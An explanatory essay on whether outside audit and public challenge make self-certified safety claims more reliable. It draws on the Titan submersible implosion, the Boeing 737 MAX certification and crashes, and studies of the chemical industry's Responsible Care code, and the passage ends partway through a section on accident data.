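# Self-certified safety and public scrutiny: when open audit and challenge make advanced technology safer

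## What self-certification, public audit and challenge mean

Self-certification is a maker's own declaration that its product or conduct meets a safety standard, often one that the maker wrote itself. This is common. The CE mark on most electrical goods sold in the European Union relies on the manufacturer's own declaration, because regulators could not inspect every product. Makers of far more dangerous things also certify themselves to some degree. Typically, such a company writes a risk protocol and then reports that it has followed it. The protocol is a procedure for identifying dangers, setting limits and deciding what to do when a limit is reached. The frontier safety frameworks that AI companies publish for their most capable models are risk protocols. Regulators, engineers and political theorists have argued for decades about whether it helps to let outsiders inspect and dispute such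 declarations, and if so, which outsiders should do it and with what powers.

### The Titan submersible

Most parts of that argument appear in the history of OceanGate, a small company in Everett, Washington, that built and ran the submersible Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive. Deep-diving submersibles normally have a hull of steel or titanium, but Titan's was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) judged the deaths preventable and named OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering protocols for safety, testing and maintenance as the primary cause.

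OceanGate could have sought an independent check of Titan from a classification society, such as the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) or DNV. These societies write technical rules for vessels and send surveyors to inspect a vessel against them, during construction and afterwards. OceanGate knew the system because ABS had classed its first submersible, Antipodes. But no society classed Titan, no state registered it and no authority inspected it.

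OceanGate openly explained why Titan was not classed in *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019), a post on its corporate blog. It argued that classing covers the vessel, while most accidents at sea come from operators' mistakes. It also said that approving a new design can take years, because no standard exists for it and examiners must learn about the design before they can judge it. The company thought Titan's sensors were better than a certificate. They monitored the hull's sounds and strain, and OceanGate said they would reveal a compromised hull in time for a safe return to the surface. By its account, they validated the hull on every dive, whereas a classed submersible had to prove its depth rating only every three years.

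By then people who knew submersibles had told OceanGate otherwise. In January 2018 David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, inspected the vessel, listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and argued in a two-hour meeting for more testing of the hull. OceanGate fired him four days later. In February he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety. In March members of the submersible industry drafted a letter to Rush, which more than 20 professionals signed. The Coast Guard keeps it among its exhibits under the name of the Marine Technology Society (2018), a professional body. The signers feared outcomes "from minor to catastrophic" and objected that OceanGate advertised Titan as meeting or exceeding DNV's standards while showing no intention of following DNV's rules. At a minimum, they wanted DNV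 or ABS to review and witness the prototype tests.

The critics of 2018 were worried about an earlier hull than the one that imploded. In May 2019 a pilot inspecting Titan found a crack about four feet long in the carbon fibre. OceanGate eventually scrapped that hull and built another, which took paying passengers to the Titanic from 2021. The critics did not foresee the particular failure, but their objections to the untested use of the material and the absence of outside validation applied equally to the replacement. In June 2026 investigators reported, in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, that OceanGate never checked the finished cylinder's properties against the theoretical values in its design. It therefore did not know how many dives to the Titanic's depth the hull would survive.

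### Who checks, and with what powers

A maker's own staff can check its work, as Lochridge did at OceanGate. OceanGate also had a scoring system, the Risk Index, under which three "strikes" should have cancelled a dive. The U.S. Coast Guard found no dive that the company had cancelled for this reason and no record of how the company calculated the index. Employees left the index to Rush, who most wanted the dives and decided whether they were safe. He was also the chief pilot and, in the absence of anyone else, the safety officer.

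Customers also carry out checks. Airlines inspect aircraft before accepting delivery, and large manufacturers audit their suppliers. Titan's customers were passengers, whom OceanGate called "mission specialists". They had the strongest of reasons to check the vessel but almost no way to do so. They could discuss the liability waiver in detail only after they had paid and travelled to the port. When a crack in the hull ended the 2019 season, OceanGate wrote to them that the support ship had withdrawn, but did not mention the crack.

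A third-party audit is a check by a body separate from both the maker and its customers, whoever pays for it. Classification is therefore a third-party audit, even though the vessel's owner pays the classification society. Working with a well-known partner is not enough. OceanGate advertised its ties to Boeing, NASA and the University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory, and readers of its website could easily have thought that one of them had approved the design. Boeing had done a feasibility study, but OceanGate did not follow the study's recommendations, and both Boeing and the laboratory withdrew. Delegated certification is a hybrid in which a regulator legally grants approval tasks to the manufacturer's own employees, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner.

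What the checker can see and do matters just as much. Disclosure means publishing safety information, whether or not anyone has the power to act on it. OceanGate disclosed a fair amount. It stated on its blog that Titan was not classed, and in its waivers it described the vessel as experimental and listed death among the hazards.

A safety claim is auditable if outsiders can check it against evidence. OceanGate's central claim, that the sensors would give warning in time, was not auditable because the company kept the recordings on its own servers. The claim did not hold up once investigators obtained them. OceanGate had never aborted a dive because of a warning from the system, and three of the eight acoustic sensors had recorded nothing over the last nine dives for which data survive. A University of Washington engineer testified that the system could help determine, between dives, whether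 the hull was still fit for use, but that it was not designed to predict an imminent failure during a dive.

A safety claim is contestable if outsiders have a procedure for challenging it and receiving an answer. No such procedure existed for Titan's hull. A committee member of the Marine Technology Society shared the draft letter with Rush, who telephoned the committee's chair to complain. According to the Society's *Message From MTS Leadership* (2023), the two "agreed to disagree on the technical topics". Lochridge's complaint did enter a formal procedure, but under a law that protects seamen from retaliation, so a ruling that OceanGate had wronged him would not have obliged the company to defend the hull.

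Titan's critics had no power over it, but the U.S. Coast Guard had legal authority and never examined the vessel. The Coast Guard concluded after the accident that Titan had been a US vessel all along, because Americans owned it, and that US rules require a certificate of inspection for a submersible that carries even one paying passenger. OceanGate helped to keep Titan unexamined. It asked the Bahamas about registration in 2019, learned that the Bahamas would insist on classing, and did not write again. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, knew that Titan was sailing from St John's but did not know that it had no flag. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that, with no binding international standard, safety depended largely on what owners chose to do.

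### Five links

Before outside scrutiny can prevent an accident, several things have to go right in sequence:

1. Evidence of the fault is visible.
2. Someone able to understand the evidence looks at it.
3. That person reports the fault to somebody who can act.
4. The maker must answer.
5. The maker fixes the fault, which is what regulators call remediation.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and OceanGate managed to supply an example of each.

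The 2019 crack was nearly invisible. A coating covered the carbon fibre on the outside and a plastic insert covered it on the inside, except for a three-quarter-inch gap into which the pilot shone a light. OceanGate did not tell any customer, authority or classification society about the crack, and a former intern told investigators that employees were told to keep it secret. Experts elsewhere in the submersible industry therefore had no chance to examine it.

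People can also miss a problem in data they already have. In July 2022, as OceanGate's submersible Titan neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive, those aboard heard a loud bang. The hull's strain readings changed from then on, but OceanGate's staff plotted strain against elapsed time, which concealed the change. Investigators plotted the same readings against depth, which showed that the hull had begun to behave differently. Publishing the data might have helped if an engineer who knew composites had taken an interest. Sending it to the Coast Guard might not have helped, because the agency's guidance on submersibles dated from 1993 and, by its own account, its inspectors lacked the training to assess such vessels.

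Reports went astray for more mundane reasons. On 26 February 2018 an OSHA investigator emailed Lochridge's case to a Coast Guard officer who had formerly handled such complaints. Forensic examiners later established that the officer never received the email, though he had received and forwarded others. OSHA, which had a backlog of cases, never started its own investigation. Meanwhile, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*, OceanGate asked Lochridge to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 for legal costs. It sued him in June. Washington State had no law at the time against lawsuits meant to silence complainants, because its supreme court had struck down the old one in 2015. Lochridge withdrew his complaint in December. The Marine Technology Society's board thought the industry's letter fell outside the society's by-laws and never formally sent it.

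Lochridge testified that an OSHA investigation might have prevented the tragedy, Fortune (2024) reported. The U.S. Coast Guard similarly said that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic dives. That seems plausible, though the deaths came five years after the complaint and in a second hull, and Rush had shown that he could find another jurisdiction.

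A test dive in April 2019 is more instructive because this time the evidence, the expert and the report were all in place. The owner of another submersible joined the dive in Titan and heard noises from the hull that he compared to gunshots. Within days he wrote to Rush that the noises suggested a local flaw that was getting worse under pressure, and asked what results would make OceanGate stop. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to gather data, and nothing required him to do more.

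That same spring OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve the Titanic expedition because he had seen the hull flex too much and the alarms go off. Rush had to schedule more test dives, and a pre-dive inspection during that campaign turned up the crack. This was the only objection in the story that stopped anything, and it came from an insider with a veto. Rush fired him in July. Before the 2023 season Rush left the post vacant, which the investigators thought removed the last person who might have blocked that season's dives.

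Even then, OceanGate replaced the cracked hull without changing the habits that had led to the crack. Rush wanted to grind out the crack and dive again in three weeks, and the company retired the hull only after tests at an outside pressure facility confirmed the damage. The new hull made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it took passengers towards 3,840 metres.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the five links holds nine times in ten, independently of the others. All five then hold with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. More critics improve the odds, because each begins a new chain. With four independent chains, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.59)⁴, or about 0.97. Titan had at least four competent critics, but all their chains depended on the same fourth link, Rush. When every chain shares a link, the chance of success cannot exceed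 that link's reliability, however many critics there are.

### Who should do the checking

OceanGate's blog post is a fair statement of the view that makers should police themselves. Those who hold this view argue that the designers of a new technology know it best and that standards describe older technology. They expect an outside examiner either to delay the work for years or to approve something he does not understand. The company cited SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic as firms that relied on experienced insiders.

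OceanGate was right that operation matters as much as design. Rush once had the forward dome secured with four bolts instead of 18 to save time, and it fell off as the ship hauled Titan aboard. A class certificate might not have prevented that. The appeal to inside knowledge is harder to defend, because it assumes that the knowledgeable insiders are still there and that somebody listens to them. Lahey directly contradicted the claim of novelty. In *Statement of Patrick Lahey*, testimony to the US House of Representatives, he argued that any peer review would have disqualified the hull because its material degraded with normal use. Lahey has an interest in the matter, since he builds submersibles that do have class. Still, an ABS engineer could tell the Coast Guard's hearing how to store a carbon-fibre hull: ventilated, out of the sun, and between 60 and 90 degrees Fahrenheit. Titan had spent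 the winter before its last season uncovered in a Newfoundland car park, at temperatures as low as 1.4 degrees Fahrenheit.

Others would keep outside review but make it confidential. A manager who expects a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer to read the findings will write less down, and a reviewer who likes his hosts will soften what he publishes. Both can be blunt in private, and nuclear operators have organised peer review on this reasoning. Titan's history supports the claim that people are franker in private, since the frankest judgments of the hull came in Lochridge's report and the email about the gunshots, neither of which was public. They also had no effect. Rush told the chair of the Marine Technology Society's submersible committee that he was leaving the association, and the chair replied that he had never paid to join. Private criticism needs backing from someone the company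 cannot ignore, perhaps an insurer, a regulator, or peers whose good opinion it needs.

The best-known argument for giving the public a formal role comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. Regulators and firms deal with each other year after year, and co-operation between them is often cheaper and more effective than prosecution. But this closeness also makes regulatory capture easy, where the regulator comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a public interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between regulator and firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. The group can catch what the other two have missed or agreed to overlook. To guard against the firm capturing the group as well, or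 zealots running it, they would let rival groups compete to replace it.

This goes well beyond publicity, since information serves the first link of the chain and the right to sue serves the fourth. Ayres and Braithwaite also recommended that companies in some industries write their own rules, on condition that the regulator approves the rules and that breaking them is an offence. By their reasoning, the problem with OceanGate's safety manual would be that OceanGate could ignore it without penalty. The proposal needs a group with the skill and money to do the work, and it is not clear who would have volunteered to represent the passengers of deep-sea submersibles. The industry's own experts came closest, but they had no standing.

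In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else, well ahead of any evidence that it worked. Auditors often cannot inspect the work directly, so they inspect the system that manages it, checking whether the organisation has procedures and keeps records. Organisations learn to supply these, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people.

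OceanGate would have had plenty of paperwork for such an auditor to check. Only four pages of its 155-page health and safety manual dealt with dive safety. The manual provided for a director of safety, but investigators could not identify anyone who had held the job. The company also had a procedure for incident reports, but it could not later find any of the 12 reports listed in its maintenance records. Power's criticism applies to third-party audits as much as to a maker's own, so hiring an outside auditor does not solve the problem if the auditor reads the manual and never tests the hull. He was describing a tendency, though, and some audits avoid it. Classification surveyors inspect the metal, and the U.S. Coast Guard credits the established deep-sea protocols with a strong safety record among commercial submersibles.

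The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a different doubt in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She observed that institutions had become more transparent, but the public did not seem to trust them more. This did not surprise her, because openness removes secrecy, but deception is what destroys trust, and publishing large amounts of material can make deception easier. People who know that everything they write will become public may also write more evasively. O'Neill wanted people to be able to place trust well, rather than simply to trust more, and for that they need ways to check what others tell them and to question the people telling them. OceanGate's customers knew from the waivers that Titan was experimental and might kill them, but they had no way to find out that the dive count they were given included 49 dives by the scrapped hull.

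## The Boeing 737 MAX and safety approval delegated to the manufacturer

Titan went to sea without anyone's approval, but an airliner cannot enter service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that its design meets the safety rules. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf had done most of the work of approving it. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that few pilots had heard of pushed the nose down until the crew lost control.

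### How delegation works

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. The FAA delegates because the people who best understand an airliner's systems usually work for the company that designed them, and because it has too few engineers to examine everything itself. The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. An FAA office of roughly 45 people, about half of them engineers, oversaw the approximately 1,500 Boeing employees who had authority to act for the agency.

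The FAA is meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever is new or critical to safety. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

The FAA changed how it delegated safety approval shortly before Boeing began the MAX. It used to appoint individual engineers as delegates, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, which lets an approved manufacturer appoint and manage the delegates itself. Boeing paid and supervised its delegates, known as authorized representatives, and its managers filtered their questions to the FAA, partly to reduce the load on the agency's engineers. A Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that delegates used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not judge as the FAA would,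 a check the engineer believed was gone.

Defenders of delegation could point out that US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 with only one passenger death in total. The FAA's acting head was still citing this record in May 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, and it was still accurate because both aircraft belonged to foreign airlines. The record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation makes designs safe, because training, maintenance and air traffic control also contribute to safety, and a design flaw can affect the figures only once the aircraft is in service.

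### How MCAS reached the cockpit

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. The 737 sits low because its design dates from 1967, when passengers often boarded by stairs, and Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher. As a result, at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), thrust tended to pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilot's control column also went slack during one manoeuvre required for certification, although the FAA requires a smooth feel.

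Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing had already put a system of the same name on a military tanker, with protections that were all missing from the MAX when it entered service. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, had limited power, and let the pilot cancel it by pulling back on the stick.

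The first warning came in November 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond in about four seconds. Boeing's notes also gave four seconds as the typical time, so the assumption had some basis.

The assumption about crew response mattered because engineers decide how much protection a design needs by rating the consequences of each possible failure. Under FAA guidance, no single component's failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, so the system did not need a second sensor. That rating makes sense if crews react in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours and that one crew in ten reacts too slowly. A catastrophe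 then occurs once in a million flight hours, a thousand times the one-in-a-billion rate that regulators generally treat as the maximum.

Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew of it. Any of them could have told the FAA, but no rule required them to, and the House Committee found no evidence that any of them did.

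In 2013 Boeing employees discussed what to call the system and, according to the minutes, were concerned that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS internally and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Boeing's lawyers later objected that its employees had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it "new". The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the existence of MCAS from regulators, but complained that the descriptions drew attention away from what the system could do.

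An authorized representative also noticed the reliance on one sensor. In December 2015 the representative asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA stands for angle of attack), but the question stayed inside Boeing. These sensors stick out near the aircraft's nose, where birds and jetways hit them. CNN later found at least 216 reports in an FAA database, going back to 2004, of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. The FAA therefore had the data on how often the sensors failed, and Boeing knew that MCAS depended on one of them.

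Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful. At first it worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS operate there too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts failed. The chief project engineer approved the change, relying on engineers who did not report to him. He told the committee that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

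About three hours after that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. If so, that information did not reach the official who decided what pilots needed to read.

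In June 2016 a test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept activating. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so but said a pilot might fight the system and end up badly out of trim, which later happened to the crews in both crashes. An adviser to an authorized representative asked what would happen if a sensor failed and was wrongly told that MCAS would shut down immediately. An FAA engineer might have spotted the mistake, but nobody sent the exchange to the FAA.

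The FAA had one more opportunity to review MCAS itself, because it had initially kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered the system. It delegated the first to Boeing in December 2016 and the second in January 2017, two months before certification. Across the whole project, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

Pilots and airlines had the strongest reason to object. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and held options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The FAA eventually approved a computer course that it estimated would take about two hours. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator training in 2017, the chief technical pilot argued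 against it and talked at least one out of it. Boeing's chief executive later defended leaving MCAS out of the manual by saying that pilots needed to know how to fly the aircraft and that extra system details would not help them.

An alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing kept delivering the aircraft without telling the FAA or its customers.

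### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a refurbished sensor that a mechanic had just installed. The sensor read too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

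Within ten days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin to pilots and the FAA issued an emergency directive, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had included the name in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked. In December the FAA estimated that without a software fix the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, perhaps because the predicted crashes were spread over decades and there seemed to be enough time.

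On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight out of Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. They had far less evidence than the FAA, but they could act without its agreement or Boeing's. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

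### Delegation, information or money

Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the rules. After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no "noncompliances". The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached a similar view in its February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. As AVweb reported, the auditors accepted that both parties had followed established processes. They blamed a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS on limits in those processes, including poor guidance on adding new technology to old models.

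The House report was harsher and referred to regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the House report's main facts match those in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the FAA itself had commissioned from a panel of its own experts, NASA and foreign aviation authorities.

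The panel's evidence mostly supports the view that information failed to reach the right people. Different groups within the FAA each knew something about MCAS, but none knew everything. FAA engineers write an "issue paper" when a design raises an unusual question. They wrote 88 for the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that a fully informed FAA would probably have required an issue paper on MCAS, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The panel also found that Boeing's procedures discouraged delegates from taking concerns directly to the FAA.

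This account is persuasive about the period before certification, but it does not explain why Boeing's employees wanted MCAS to attract less attention, or why the FAA left the aircraft in service after December 2018, when it knew far more.

Critics of delegation itself argue that nobody can reliably judge their own employer's work. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, 39 per cent of the authorized representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These results are alarming because the representatives' task was to represent the regulator. However, the survey does not show whether anyone gave in to the pressure, and two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee that they did not consider the problem significant.

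In February 2017, a month before the MAX was approved, three unions representing FAA staff warned the agency that it was shifting effort from early review to audits after certification, and that these audits were unlikely to catch unsafe features. The unions, which had no power to stop the change, also said it was contrary to human nature to expect a company with large sums at stake to always make the right finding.

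But the delegates often asked the right questions. Several raised the dangers of MCAS within Boeing, though they had no duty to tell the FAA and no safe way to do so. The committee also examined only Boeing's delegates, so its report cannot show whether other manufacturers under the same system had the same problems. And the FAA kept the review of the MCAS safety analyses for itself until the last months of certification, yet with unclear documents and few staff, it did not discover the flaw.

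A third explanation is that commercial pressure was strong enough to influence any approver, even a regulator that did all the work itself. The MAX managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The FAA excused Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system, partly because of the expense. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for Boeing's 787. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited across the wider safety organisation replied, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply, but the cases in which managers overruled specialists are evidence independent of the survey.

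The FAA did not always give in to pressure. In early 2019 Boeing asked it to require only the lightest form of training on MCAS, reading printed material. The agency replied on 1 March that this might not be enough and that Boeing was proceeding at its own risk. FAA staff could resist when they understood what they were reviewing, which is a reason to take the information failures seriously even if money caused many of them.

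Each explanation accounts for a different part of what happened. Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS, and delegation put the people who knew most about it under Boeing's management. Because of poor communication, the FAA could not correct for either problem. Ending delegation would have removed the second problem but required a much larger FAA, and the agency's managers would still have had to deal with Boeing's financial motive.

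### The 2020 law and the door plug

Bipartisan legislation followed the committee's investigation (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report*, 2021). The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command, including the ways it can fail. The FAA may not delegate the approval of a novel, critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve each delegate individually. Neither the company nor the agency may stop delegates from talking to FAA staff, and a company that interferes with delegates' work faces civil penalties.

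Most of these provisions address something that went wrong with MCAS. They strengthen communication between the manufacturer and the regulator but do little to open safety analyses to airlines, pilots or the public. Two months after the law passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General found it was still unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's delegates. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

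On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit, called a door plug, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts had been missing from the plug. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded its removal, so nobody inspected it after workers closed it. The board blamed Boeing for inadequately training, guiding and overseeing its factory workers, and found that the FAA had dealt ineffectively with Boeing's repeated record-keeping failures.

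This was a manufacturing fault rather than a design fault like MCAS, and Boeing had received warnings about the factory too. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Renton, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality and that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He told the House Committee that when he suggested halting production, as the armed forces would, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

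The door plug is also evidence that it is not enough for a regulator to take back its authority. Since 2019 the FAA had issued the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, including the Alaska Airlines aircraft. This certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. But an inspector at the end of the production line could not see bolts behind a finished cabin wall, and without a record of the work he had no reason to look for them.

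After the accident the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegates had made retaliation against them harder, but that managers could still punish them through pay and the order of layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the delegate had judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

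Later that month the FAA returned part of Boeing's authority. Boeing's delegates could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The agency said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching the assembly lines. In October it raised the 737 MAX production limit to 42 a month.

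## The chemical industry's own safety code and public disclosure of hazards

After the 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress improved the flow of safety information between Boeing and its regulator but gave the public little of it. Congress had given the public much more after an earlier disaster in the chemical industry. In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. Another of the company's pesticide plants, at Institute, West Virginia, leaked soon afterwards. In 1986 Congress passed a law that made manufacturers report how much of each listed toxic chemical each plant released, for a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1990 it also required plants holding dangerous quantities of certain chemicals to write accident plans.

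At about the same time, the industry wrote its own safety code, called Responsible Care. The code and the disclosure laws covered many of the same plants, so researchers could use the published figures to check whether the companies that had promised to pollute less were doing so.

### A code without penalties

The roughly 180 members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made most of the US industry's output. They ratified the Responsible Care code in October 1989. The companies shared a reputation, because people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not tell one chemical company from another, and a careful company suffered for the accidents of a careless one. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Other trade associations have written environmental codes for similar reasons. Nash found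 such codes only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. These specified what a company should organise but set no required results. The section on pollution, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish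 one another.

There were good reasons to think the code might work anyway. Executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, and companies that meet regularly can teach each other cheaper ways to cut waste. The worry was that a company with a poor record would join to improve its reputation and then do nothing.

In an influential test, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the Inventory's figures for 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored every plant by how far its emissions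 were above or below that figure.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. The second result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the code did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990. Members kept their old pace while non-members sped up, perhaps because the code led critics to focus on firms outside it.

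Firms choose whether to join, so any such comparison can mislead. The code will look less effective than it is if firms that find it hard to cut pollution join in order to learn, and more effective than it is if firms that were going to clean up anyway join for the publicity. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to avoid this problem by using the circumstances of a firm's other plants, which affect its decision to join but not pollution at the plant under study. For example, if Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has a reason to join. Joining also enrols its plant in Louisiana, where the New Jersey pressure has no direct effect on emissions.

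Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase is equivalent to more than three years of lost progress. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study with fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in a few. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average, nor did King and Lenox.

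### The same code and accidents

By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that employers must report because they killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

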